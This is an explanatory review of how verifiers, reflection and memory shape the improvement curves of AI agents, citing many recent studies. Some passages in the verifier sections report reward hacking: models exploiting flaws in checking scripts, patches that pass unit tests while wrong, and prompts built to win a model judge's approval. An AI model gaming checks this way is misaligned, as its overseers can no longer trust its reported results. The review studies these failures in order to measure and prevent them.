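The ranking doesn't show whether a verifier tends to reject good work or accept bad work. When answer keys for mathematics err, they mostly reject good work. According to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99% of the answers these keys accept are correct, but the keys reject 7–14% of correct answers on average, and 42–65% on general science questions. Much of this depends on how the checker is configured. Four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of answers, all of which were equivalent to the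 reference.

Unit tests more often accept bad work than reject good work. On 28.5% of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software bugs, an attacker who could keep trying found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Model-written tests meant to fix this weakness can instead reject good work. In one set, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected even the reference patch.

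Model judges usually lean towards acceptance too. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, one judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. Some model judges approve a response containing only a colon.

Proof checkers are the most reliable source of feedback, but they check only whether a proof is valid for the statement they are given. One audit of five benchmarks of formal proofs produced 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove.

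Environments give a more direct signal, but a script usually has to check the outcome. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which 13 leading models, given tasks that required using tools, exploited flaws in such scripts in 0–22.3% of cases.

When a model judges its own work, its errors as a judge are correlated with its errors as a writer. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that rewards based on confidence favour the mistakes the model is most confident about. They also describe an experiment in which models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and a single outside check in the third round restarted progress.

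### How much noise a loop can tolerate

A verifier that makes random mistakes can still support learning. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed reinforcement learning, in which training makes rewarded answers more likely. Let *q* be the model's chance of giving a wrong answer to a question. It changes as

dq/dt = −η · (J/σ) · q²(1 − q)²

where *J* = *a* − *b*, η is the size of the training step and σ is the spread of the rewards. If *J* is positive, wrong answers die out. If it is zero the model drifts, and if it is negative wrong answers take over. Random noise above that threshold slows learning without changing where it ends. On the MATH-500 figures, *J* is about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the model judge.

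Experimental results mostly agree on the direction, but noise can do more than delay learning. Gupta and Joshi cite a coding experiment in which the final score was 20.8 with clean rewards. With *J* at 0.3, it was 16.0 when most errors rejected correct programs and 14.6 when most accepted wrong ones. Training runs are finite, so slower learning usually means a lower final score. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a smaller drop in peak score, from 0.892 to 0.869, when both error rates rose from 5% to 30%, though with one random seed for each setting.

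Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous if the agent can learn to trigger them, which is one form of reward hacking, but not every flaw leads to reward hacking. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models from three families against unit tests known to accept some wrong programs, and the share of wrong programs among those rewarded did not rise. Still, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated in tasks that the researchers could identify before training. Auditing the tests before the loop starts would therefore catch much of the problem.

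### When the acceptance test is too weak

A loop can also stall because its acceptance test can't distinguish a real improvement from noise. In *Local-First RSI*, Wang and Kong (2026) ran a loop on a single laptop. An 8-billion-parameter model rewrote the prompt that a 4-billion-parameter model used to condense text, and a fixed program scored the condensed text from 0 to 2 by checking which required items it kept. The loop adopted a new prompt only if a statistical test showed it was better.

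In the first two versions of the experiment, 30 rounds in a row were inconclusive, although the new prompts had scored higher on average. One cause was the pass-or-fail score, which had too few possible values to show moderate improvements. The other was a statistical test that pooled the scores from all the texts, so differences in difficulty between texts counted as noise.

Pooling scores across texts can hide a consistent improvement. Suppose the old prompt scores 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.4 and 1.7 on six texts, and the new one scores 0.2 higher on each. A pooled comparison gives an average difference of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.32, which looks like noise. A paired comparison, which compares the two prompts on each text, shows six improvements out of six. If the prompts were equally good, that would happen by chance one time in 64.

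After Wang and Kong switched to a graded score and a paired test, the loop accepted a change in the first round. In two pilot runs of ten rounds, the score rose from 0.65 to about 1.9, close to the 2.0 that a prompt written by hand scored. Before the switch, an observer could easily have concluded that the models had reached their limit.

They also compared the scoring program with a 32-billion-parameter model as judge. Across three trials, they planted 11 prompts designed to get a judge's approval without improving the work. The judge accepted eight of them and never chose the one real improvement, while the program accepted none and chose it every time. The program suited this job because it could check directly for required items, which isn't possible for most writing.

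### How much detail the feedback contains

A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information and doesn't tell the agent what to change. At one stage of Wang and Kong's experiment, the model proposing new prompts received only lists of missing items and suggested the same vague fix for more than ten rounds. One verbatim example of the smaller model's failed output ended the stall at once. But the example may not have been essential, because in later runs a summary of past changes and their results, with no example, also led to improvement in all three attempts. The average final scores with examples, with summaries and with both differed too little to distinguish from noise.

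Detailed feedback can also help a loop when none of its existing candidates is correct. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) fed the verifier's evidence back to the model to write new candidates. On programming problems where all five original attempts were wrong, this produced a correct solution 15.4% of the time with a Gemma model and 3.3% with a Qwen model. Selection alone would have solved none of these problems because it can only choose among existing answers, but some new attempts would probably have succeeded even without the feedback. Across 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the method beat plain selection in nine, tied in four and lost in three.

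More evidence is not always better. In *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026) studied loops in which a language model repeatedly edits a program or a prompt. They tested three choices that engineers often make without discussing them: the program the loop starts from, how many steps of each attempt the model receives, and how many attempts it receives at once.

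Each choice affected the results, but the best setting depended on the task. On one machine-learning task, the best program that began as several small functions beat 86.6% of entries on a public leaderboard, against 72.7% for the best that began as a single function. On another task, starting with a single function did better, 75.6% to 54.6%. Showing the model a long stretch of play worked better than updating after every move in four Atari games and worse in the other four. When the loop rewrote prompts for reasoning tasks, a batch of one example worked best on three of eight tasks, a batch of three on another three, and a batch of five on the other two.

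Nie and colleagues then varied all three choices together while Claude Sonnet 5 rewrote an agent's harness. Around one reference setting, the test score ranged from 33% to 80% when they changed the starting harness, from 40% to 80% when they changed the number of visible steps, and from 47% to 80% when they changed the batch size. They conclude that the starting harness matters most, but each score comes from only 15 tasks, so the ranking of the three choices is uncertain. The 18 scores in their main grid have a standard deviation of about 11 points, and chance alone could produce up to 13 if every setting were equally good.

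They also propose a rule for dividing a limited context between more attempts and more detail about each one. If the model sees *B* attempts of up to *L* steps, the number of tokens is roughly

C = c(code) + B · [c(task) + c(step) · L]

where c(code) is the length of the program, c(task) the fixed cost of describing one task and c(step) the cost of one step. The rule sets *L* to about two-thirds of c(task)/c(step), which came to 8 steps on the command-line tasks where they developed it and 51 on a set of software engineering tasks. On the software tasks, it came within 0.8 points of the best of three settings at every budget. Always choosing the longest traces fell short by 2.9 points on average, and always choosing the largest batch by 3.1. When they derived the rule from the software tasks and applied it to the command-line ones, the average shortfall was 3.8 points, still smaller than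 for either alternative.

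## Reading the improvement curve of reflection

In a reflection loop, the coding agent writes a patch and runs the tests. If they fail, a model reads the record of the attempt and writes a critique, which the harness adds to the prompt before the agent tries to fix the same bug again. The loop ends when the tests pass or the budget runs out.

Only the text in the prompt changes between rounds of reflection. The weights, tools and task stay the same, so any improvement has to come from the critique or from trying again.

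*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) includes a critique prompt for use after an agent fails to get through a maze. The prompt tells the model to describe, in at most five sentences, the strategy the agent followed and the specific reason it failed, with coordinates. It also tells the model that the agent will not see the failed transcript and that the critique must not repeat earlier lessons.

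### Reflexion and Self-Refine

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on 134 household tasks in AlfWorld. In one task, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up the mug but failed because it tried to use the lamp from the wrong place. Its critique was that it should have first found the lamp, which was on desk 1. It succeeded on the second attempt.

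The agent kept its last three critiques and solved 130 of the 134 tasks over 12 consecutive trials. The number solved jumped after the first trial and then rose steadily. A control agent that retried without critiques stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials, and finished about 22 percentage points behind. Both curves count all tasks solved so far, so retrying explains part of each rise but not the gap between them. Both agents had the same number of trials, but the comparison did not account for the tokens spent on critiques.

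A smaller test measured the effects of the critique and the feedback separately. On 50 hard programming problems in Rust, GPT-4 solved 60% in one attempt and 68% with both model-written tests and critiques. With tests but no critiques it stayed at 60%, and with critiques but no tests it fell to 52%. The gain and the loss are only four problems each, but they suggest that the agent needed both a signal that something was wrong and an explanation of it.

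Reflection did not help on every benchmark. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improving and its critiques were not useful. They attribute this to the variety of search queries that the shop demands, whereas AlfWorld lists the permitted actions. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, reflection lowered GPT-4's score from 80.1% to 77.1%. The agent stopped revising a program once it passed the tests the agent had written, but 16.3% of the programs that passed were wrong. On HumanEval, a similar benchmark where reflection raised the score from 80.1% to 91.0%, only 1.4% of the programs that passed were wrong.

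*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used one model to write a draft, criticise it and revise it, with all earlier drafts and critiques in the prompt. The paper reported scores by round, averaged over three models.

| Task | First draft | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making code faster | 22.0 | 27.0 | 27.9 | 28.8 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 33.9 | 34.9 | 36.1 | 36.8 |
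| Writing a sentence with up to 30 required concepts | 29.0 | 40.3 | 46.7 | 49.7 |

In the first and third rows, improvement is fastest at the start, as is typical. The sentence task improved most, probably because a missing concept is easy to spot and add. People also preferred the refined outputs to all four independent samples, so the extra attempts alone don't explain the gains.

In mathematics, the gains were 0 to 0.2 points. ChatGPT's critique was "everything looks good" for 94% of the answers, so it had nothing to revise. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 failures in mathematics and code and traced 33% to a critique that put the error in the wrong place, 61% to a critique that suggested the wrong fix, and 6% to a bad revision after a good critique.

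### A formula for the curve

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, extend the arithmetic of a single revision to the whole curve. If the repair rate *R* and the spoiling rate *H* stay constant, accuracy after *t* rounds is

Aₜ = U − αᵗ(U − A₀), with U = R/(R + H) and α = 1 − R − H

Accuracy approaches the ceiling *U* wherever it starts, so a model that starts above its ceiling gets worse with every round. α is *r*, the ratio of each round's gain to the previous one. If a model starts at 50% and each round corrects 30% of its wrong answers but changes 10% of its right answers to wrong ones, its ceiling is 75% and its α is 0.6. Its first three gains are 10, 6 and 3.6 points, as in the earlier example with *r* = 0.6.

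The predictions, made from a single round, closely matched five-round curves for eight models, most of them small or from 2024 or earlier. Those models had no outside feedback. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) found that without such feedback, revision may be little more than generating another sample.

If an answer key protects the right answers, *H* is zero and the ceiling is 100%. Accuracy did reach 100% when Yang, Zhang and colleagues supplied such a key, perhaps because several of their datasets offer only a few possible answers. In *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the models also kept every right answer, and GPT-4.1 mini critiqued the wrong ones with access to the correct answer and, where available, the worked solution. Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then more slowly. But after ten rounds on AIME 2024, a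 set of 30 competition problems, even the best models were 15–25 points below the score they would have reached by applying all the feedback. *R* evidently falls, because the errors that survive the early rounds are harder to repair.

### Fifty rounds on newer models

Tu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement*, ran much longer loops with reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. In each round, the model saw the question, all its earlier attempts and any feedback on them. The feedback was a model's critique, the result of running the code, a statement of whether the answer was correct, or nothing. The main experiments lasted 20 rounds on six benchmarks of mathematics, coding and knowledge.

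They then extended the loop to 50 rounds for GPT-5 mini, o4-mini and o3-mini. On AIME 2025, the average gain was 16.7% in the first 20 rounds and 2.2% in the next 30. On OmniMath, a set of olympiad problems, it was 21.2% and then 3.5%. The paper doesn't define these percentages, but they are probably points of accuracy, since five of AIME 2025's 30 problems would be 16.7 points. If so, progress on AIME slowed from about 0.8 points per round to less than 0.1, and the last 30 rounds added an average of about two-thirds of a problem per model. Part of the slowdown may be because there was little room left to improve, as GPT-5 mini's best AIME scores were above 90%, but gains also slowed on OmniMath, where there was more room.

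With almost the same number of tokens, models that criticised their own attempts averaged 83.8% on AIME, against 74.1% for models that saw their earlier attempts without feedback. In another set of averages in the paper, the advantage was only 4.4 points. The main results also use the best of the 20 rounds, which a user couldn't identify without an answer key. When Tu and colleagues told GPT-5 mini after every attempt that it was wrong, whether or not it was, its best AIME score was 91.7%, compared with 93.3% with its own critiques. For that model, most of the gain apparently came from trying again and picking the best round. The content of the feedback mattered more for o4-mini, which scored 83.3% when always told it was wrong and 91.1% with its own critiques.

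Correctness feedback took the average on GPQA Diamond to 99.5%, but the questions are multiple-choice, so elimination could account for much of that.

Richer feedback sometimes delayed the plateau. On AIME, Claude 4.5 Sonnet peaked at 60.0% in round 6 with its own critiques, at 70.0% in round 13 with correctness feedback, and at 76.7% in round 19 with both. On a coding benchmark, however, it peaked latest with only its own critiques, and that peak was also the lowest.

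Other recent curves flatten at different points. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) ran three models for ten rounds on 50 coding tasks and found that most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while cost rose roughly linearly. In *Reflective Reasoning for SQL Generation* (2026), GPT-5 went from about 85% to 95% on database queries in three rounds and then stopped improving. But in *TableSeek* (2026), which tested searches across table collections, Qwen3-30B's hit rate rose from 0.201 to 0.392 over seven rounds. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B started higher, at 0.306, and levelled off at 0.368 after round 5. A fixed limit of three rounds would have cut off much of the larger model's improvement.

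### Why the curve flattens early

The simplest cause is that the correctable errors run out. *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (2025) measures this with a fix rate, the number of problems newly solved in a round divided by the number still unsolved when it began. Even a constant fix rate makes the total flatten, as in the retry table earlier, but the fix rate usually falls too. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, fitted an exponential decay to it:

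E(t) = E₀ · e^(−λt)

The half-life is ln 2/λ, which was about 1.5 attempts for Qwen2.5-coder and 0.5 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adnan and Kuhn tested 18 models, most of which lost 60–80% of their effectiveness within two or three attempts. They describe this as a loss of debugging capability, but an agent whose ability never changed would produce a similar curve if it fixed the easy bugs first.

The agent may also repeat itself. In *Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics* (2026), the share of tasks solved rose from 62% to 70%, 75% and 79% over five attempts, but after the third attempt, new plans mostly reused earlier sequences of tools with small changes in wording. Jiang and colleagues saw models return to the same one or two options on multiple-choice questions after being told that they were wrong. Forcing the models to give an answer they had not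 tried raised accuracy, but not to the target. The two Claude 3.7 models received clear and accurate feedback but didn't apply it on 63% to 100% of the problems they never solved, depending on the benchmark. Newer models may be better at applying feedback, since Claude Opus 4.1 corrected nearly everything in *RefineBench* once it was told which items it had missed.

A third possible cause is that the context fills up with old attempts, which may distract the model or anchor it to a failed approach. Adnan and Kuhn report that clearing the history and restarting from the original problem at the right moment restored the effectiveness of debugging. But when Tu and colleagues used two memory methods to condense or select from Claude 4.5 Sonnet's history, its best AIME score fell from 60.0% to 56.7% with one method (one fewer problem solved) and to 50.0% with the other (three fewer).

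Finally, an agent usually loses what it learned from reflection when the task ends. Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026), in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, point out that an agent that learns not to revisit the same path in one maze must learn this again in the next. This doesn't flatten the curve within a task, but every new task starts from the baseline unless the agent also has a memory.

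### Telling the causes apart in a log

These causes can produce the same total score, so a reader needs each round's individual attempts, critiques and prompt length to tell them apart.

| Cause | Sign in the log | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Correctable errors have run out | Fresh attempts at the remaining tasks fail too | Supply new information, such as a more detailed test result |
| The agent repeats itself | The same diagnosis or patch returns under new wording | Reject answers it has already tried |
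| The context has filled up | Failures increase with the length of the prompt, and the agent overlooks earlier advice | Clear the history and retry with the same budget |
| The lesson is lost between tasks | First-attempt scores stay flat while the same critique appears in task after task | Carry the critique into new tasks |

Suppose the coding agent fixes 50 of 100 bugs at the first attempt (50%), then 10 of the remaining 50 (20%), 4 of 40 (10%) and 1 of 36 (3%). The evaluator then gives it one attempt at each of the 35 bugs left, with an empty history. If it fixes eight, the earlier history was hurting its performance. If it fixes none or one, the agent probably lacks the knowledge or information it needs, and more rounds of the same kind will not help.

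Two failures can be of the same type by chance, so the rate of repeated failures should be compared with the rate expected by chance. If 80% of all failures are of one type and 20% of another, two failures picked at random will match 68% of the time. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) checks whether the original type of failure recurs more often than it would in random draws from the observed mix of failures.

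*BenchTrace* (2026) grades critiques on whether they detect the failure, find the step where it happened and diagnose the cause. Agents avoided the failure significantly more often only when all three were right. Finding the step without the correct diagnosis was associated with worse results, so a critique that cites an exact line of code isn't necessarily useful.

### Training a model to reflect

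Training can make later rounds more productive. *InftyThink+* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to reason in rounds, passing a summary of its work from each round to the next. Before training, the model's accuracy on competition mathematics plateaued after a few rounds. After training, extra rounds helped substantially more, though with diminishing returns. The summaries record progress rather than critique failed attempts, so the result may not fully transfer to reflection.

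Shalev and colleagues trained the critic directly. The critic, a small model, read three or five attempts by an agent and rewrote the agent's instructions. Its reward was the agent's score when the agent repeated those tasks under the new instructions. The agent's weights never changed, but on most of the task types held back from training, it did better with the trained critic than with the untrained one.

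Training on both the critique and the retry also worked on WebShop, where *Reflexion* had failed. In *R³L* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model's retry beat its first attempt 36.5% of the time on WebShop and 73.9% of the time in AlfWorld, averaged over training. Some of those retries would have beaten the first attempt even without a critique. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the agent to act on the lesson without the critique in its prompt, which stores the lesson in the model's weights so that it lasts beyond the task. It reports gains over ordinary reinforcement learning of up to 81% in control tasks and up to 11% in tasks that use tools, with no extra computation after training.

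Gains from a trained reviser can still level off quickly. *Write, Execute, Refine* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to revise an agent's written skills after seeing how they performed. The agent's average score rose from 67.3% to 70.7% after one revision and 76.6% after two, then fell to 75.3% after a third. That drop equals about two tasks in 150, too few to tell a decline from a plateau.

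## Reading the improvement curve of memory

An agent with memory can use what it learned from reflection in later tasks, so its first-attempt score can rise from one task to the next. The baseline is the same agent with its memory wiped before every task.

### How a lesson enters memory and leaves it

Suppose the coding agent discovers that a repository's date tests pass only in the UTC time zone. It could store an episode (the full record of the attempt), a rule such as "run the date tests in UTC", or a code skill such as a script that sets the time zone to UTC and runs the tests. An episode keeps every detail but takes up a lot of space in the prompt. A rule is short but may omit the conditions under which it holds. The harness can test a script before storing it.

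To find relevant items, many systems turn each stored item and each new task into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then copy the stored items whose embeddings are closest to the task's into the prompt.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) follows one lesson as it changes. Its agents worked on simulated websites. After each task, a model judged whether the attempt had succeeded, without seeing the right answer, and wrote several lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and an explanation. A lesson called "User-Specific Information Navigation" began as advice to look for the right navigation links. The agent retrieved it for similar tasks, and in the lessons it wrote afterwards the advice was to recheck identifiers, then to use search and filters to avoid missing results, and finally to compare what it had found with the task's requirements.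 ReasoningBank only adds lessons, so the later versions presumably sit beside the earlier ones. The lesson clearly became more elaborate, but a single example doesn't show whether each version worked better than the last.

A store that only grows will eventually contain duplicates and bad advice. *Agentic Context Engineering* (ACE; Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps lessons as separate entries in a playbook. The agent marks entries as helpful or misleading while it works, and the system counts the marks. One call to the model draws lessons from the attempt, another turns them into short entries, and ordinary code merges these into the playbook and removes near-duplicates. If the time-zone rule began to mislead the coding agent, the agent would mark it as misleading more often, and the system could correct or delete that entry without changing the others.

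### Early results with and without memory

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) was an early agent with a growing library of code skills. It played Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials to make better tools. GPT-4 wrote each skill as a program, which the system stored only after a model had checked that it worked. Later programs could call earlier ones. In 160 rounds of prompting, the agent obtained 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as earlier methods. Without the library, its progress tended to level off in the later stages. Minecraft suits this kind of memory unusually well, because players need a wooden tool to get a stone one and a stone tool to get an iron one.

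ReasoningBank produced smaller but fairly consistent gains on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, and on the software bugs of SWE-bench Verified.

| Test | Model | No memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| WebArena | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 53.9% |
| WebArena | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 46.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 38.8% |
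| SWE-bench Verified | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0% | 57.4% |

The agents with memory also needed fewer steps. In one part of WebArena, their cumulative success rate stayed above that of the agent without memory as they worked through the tasks. The gain on tasks that span several websites, which Ouyang and colleagues emphasise, is only one or two tasks out of 29 for each model.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested ACE on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps by writing code. The agent averaged 42.4% without a playbook, and ACE added up to 17.1 points. Filling the prompt with worked examples from the training set added 3.6 points. The same model attempted the tasks and wrote the playbook, so the lessons did not come from a stronger model.

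### Longer streams of tasks

An agent with memory may beat the wiped agent only because its prompt contains more text. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, a survey from October 2026, therefore recommends two further controls, an agent that sees its full history and one that retrieves from a fixed source of knowledge. The choice of tasks also affects the result. *Always-On Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark that showed the harm done by memory only when the researchers controlled the extent to which later tasks could reuse earlier lessons.

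*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on six long tasks with hidden regularities, such as a database's odd naming conventions. It compared each agent's performance with and without its accumulated experience and reported the difference as a share of the room for improvement, called the normalised gain.

The best agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the prompt, gained 25.4%. With GPT-5.4, full history gained 20.1%, ACE 8.6%, and a notepad that the model edited itself 7.8%. ACE cost more than three times as much to run as full history. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history beats dedicated memory systems, but with GPT-5.4 one such system, Mem0, gained 20.2%, about the same as full history.

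The curves for the best agent differed greatly between tasks. In sales forecasting, the score rose by the third problem and then held. In a task that involved mapping radio transmitters over 90 scans, the score rose steadily as the map filled in. In three of the other tasks, the curves with and without experience nearly coincided.

In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) built a stream of 200 grid puzzles from 25 rules. Each rule appears eight times, always with a new grid, so an agent can reuse the rule but not its earlier answers. The agent gets one penalty point for every wrong answer and every worked example it requests. After the stream, Lenton and colleagues gave each agent fresh puzzles with the same rules and calculated how much lower its penalty was than that of a version with no memory.

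| What the agent carried over | Saving, Qwen3.5-9B | Saving, GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The worked examples it had bought | 37% | 44% |
| A checked program for each rule | 65% | 81% |
| Notes of its own choosing | −1% | 25% |
| Notes, with instructions to write, check and reuse programs | 3% | 74% |

When the models chose their own notes, both saved less of the budget than a simple program that replayed old examples. During the stream, GLM wrote down a rule for every puzzle type, but its harness displayed only six stored items at a time and picked them before it had any information about the next puzzle. As a result, GLM saw the right rule only 40 times out of 154. Even after it had encountered every rule, GLM used 13.6% of the budget on each puzzle it solved, compared with 17.5% without memory and 0% for an agent with perfect memory.

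The instructions also worked for GPT-6 Luna, which saved 62% to 72% in three harnesses. The harness can therefore cause a flat memory curve, so an evaluator should check the log to see whether the relevant lesson reached the prompt.

Some benchmarks that look similar don't measure the effect of memory. In the *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), agents work through 120 sequences of five professional assignments, and the best agent passes 47.7% of the levels. The exam's two settings differ in whether the agent gets feedback and a second submission. Both retain memory, so the median gain of 5.3 points between them can't be attributed to memory.

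### Why some curves rise for longer

Even a perfect memory levels off if the tasks come in a limited number of kinds. Suppose there are *m* equally common kinds. The agent succeeds with probability *p₀* on a task for which it has no lesson and *p₁* when it retrieves the right one, and it retrieves a stored lesson with probability *q*. After *n* tasks, its expected success rate on the next is

p₀ + q(p₁ − p₀) · [1 − (1 − 1/m)ⁿ]

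The part in square brackets is the chance that the agent has met this kind of task before. Each task adds 1 − 1/*m* times as much as the one before, so this is the levelling-off recurrence again, with *r* = 1 − 1/*m*. The table uses *m* = 20 kinds of task, which gives *r* = 0.95, and sets *p₀* = 20% and *p₁* = 60%.

| Tasks seen | Kinds already met | Success if it always retrieves the lesson | Success if it retrieves the lesson a quarter of the time |
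|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| 20 | 64% | 46% | 26% |
| 50 | 92% | 57% | 29% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% | 30% |

A wider range of tasks makes the curve rise for longer but more slowly. Better retrieval raises the ceiling.

Improvement from memory depends on later tasks sharing something with earlier ones. In *Continual-ARC*, GLM's notes saved 74% on familiar rules but only 7% on unfamiliar ones, a saving indistinguishable from zero. The puzzles all came from the same library of 160 basic functions, so an agent could in principle have stored these functions and combined them to solve new puzzles. No memory system did this to a measurable extent.

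Building skills out of earlier skills would delay the plateau, because it lets the agent do more on new kinds of task. *Voyager* is still the clearest case, and removing its skill library took away both this advantage and the memory of individual skills. There is little evidence in the 2026 streams that agents build skills this way on their own.

Checking lessons before storing them also helps. In *Continual-ARC*, the system that kept a program only if it reproduced the worked examples saved far more than the one that just kept the examples. Failed attempts can also be useful if the system labels them as failures. On the shopping tasks in WebArena, ReasoningBank scored 46.5% with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% when it also used lessons from failures. An older method designed to learn from successes fell from 44.4% to 42.2% when it was also given failures. The labels don't have to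 be perfect. The model that judged ReasoningBank's attempts was right 72.7% of the time, and in simulations, raising the judge's accuracy from 70% to 90% made little difference.

### Skills written by agents and by people

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills stored as folders of written instructions and sometimes scripts. Skills written by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks. For three of those combinations, the study also had the agent write its own skills.

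| Agent | No skills | Own skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

This is not quite a test of memory, because the agents had to write the skills before trying the task and so had no experience to draw on. In 10 of 12 runs that Li and colleagues audited, the agent never opened the skills it had written. The human-written skills also had an advantage, because the benchmark's reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

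Agents do better when they can test and revise their skills. In *Skill∞* (2026), an agent scored 60.7% on 83 SkillsBench tasks with skills that a system had repeatedly optimised, 56.4% with human-written skills, 45.5% with no skills and 42.9% with skills it wrote in one go. The optimised skills beat the human-written ones by fewer than four tasks, so it's safer to call the two roughly equal. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), agents' own skills helped on another benchmark, SkillLearnBench, but less than human-written ones did.

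Human-written skills are not always useful either. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) had to prune and refine the ones it took from SkillsBench because some taught things the agents already knew.

The clearest negative result outside SkillsBench comes from investment management. In *FinSkillBench* (2026), agents loaded the skills they had written in 97.7% of runs (excluding one model). The skills rarely made them more accurate, but they lengthened the prompt and added steps.

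### What bends the curve down

**Irrelevant items.** *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested ReasoningBank on streams of tasks that switched to a different group every 50 tasks. The version it tested always retrieved the lesson most similar to the current task, even if the two had little in common. After training only on database queries, the agent therefore received a database lesson with every request to operate other software. Its success rate fell up to 3.2 points below the baseline, though some of that drop could be noise. Averaged over four streams, ReasoningBank still finished 2.5 points above the baseline.

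A minimum similarity for retrieval would filter out distant lessons, but not lessons from similar-looking tasks that need the opposite response. In one group of requests, some information was missing and the agent had to ask the user for it. In a second group, the agent had everything it needed and lost marks for asking. The closest match for a request was about equally similar whether it came from the same group or the other one. After 50 tasks from the first group, the agent scored 12.5 points above the baseline on that group. After another 50 tasks from the second group, 52% of the lessons it retrieved for the first group came from the second, and its advantage on the first group had shrunk to 4.5 points.

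**Copied errors.** In SkillsBench, one agent wrote a skill for calculating the mass of a scanned object and stated confidently that the coordinates were in millimetres. In two later runs, the agent used the attached script without questioning it, and the assumption stored in memory made the calculated mass wrong by a factor of 1,000. Li and colleagues note that the benchmark later accepted the millimetre reading as well, so the instructions may have been ambiguous.

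Errors can also spread from old notes to new ones. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) varied how GPT-5.4 updated its notes over 400 steps of grid puzzles.

| How the model updated its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only added notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted notes but never rewrote them | 64.0% |
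| Only added notes, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Kept the raw episodes and wrote no notes | 76.6% |

Hiding the old notes while the model wrote new ones added 20 points, which suggests that earlier mistakes affected later lessons. Zhang, Lin and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging step, but stopping it while leaving the old notes in view added only 6.8 points.

**Loss of detail.** Even with the old notes hidden, the model did worse than with the raw episodes, so useful detail had already been lost when the model wrote the lesson down. Repeated rewriting can lose much more. Zhang, Hu and colleagues saw this when they tested an earlier memory system on AppWorld. At step 60, its notes were 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7%. In the next step, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% of an agent without memory. ACE avoids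 rewriting all the notes at once for this reason.

The damage also builds gradually. Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave coding agents full control of their own memory while they worked through a stream of grid puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Peak | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

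Part of each decline is probably an artefact, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate the true peak. But two of the models finished below the baseline, and a separate experiment with ten repetitions showed a similar loss. On 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory, its average success rate was 58.5% with no memory, 55.1% after one pass of note-taking and 38.5% after ten. The notes came from correct solutions to those same puzzles. An evaluator who stopped at the peak in the table would have concluded that memory worked well for all four models.

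The practical remedy is to keep the raw episodes, at least until the new notes score higher on a held-out test. On AlfWorld's household tasks, putting past episodes in the prompt raised GPT-5.4 mini from 54% to 90%, while ACE's notes raised it to 79%, or 85% when ACE had access to correct solutions. Raw episodes alone won't work for a long stream of tasks, because they eventually no longer fit in the prompt.

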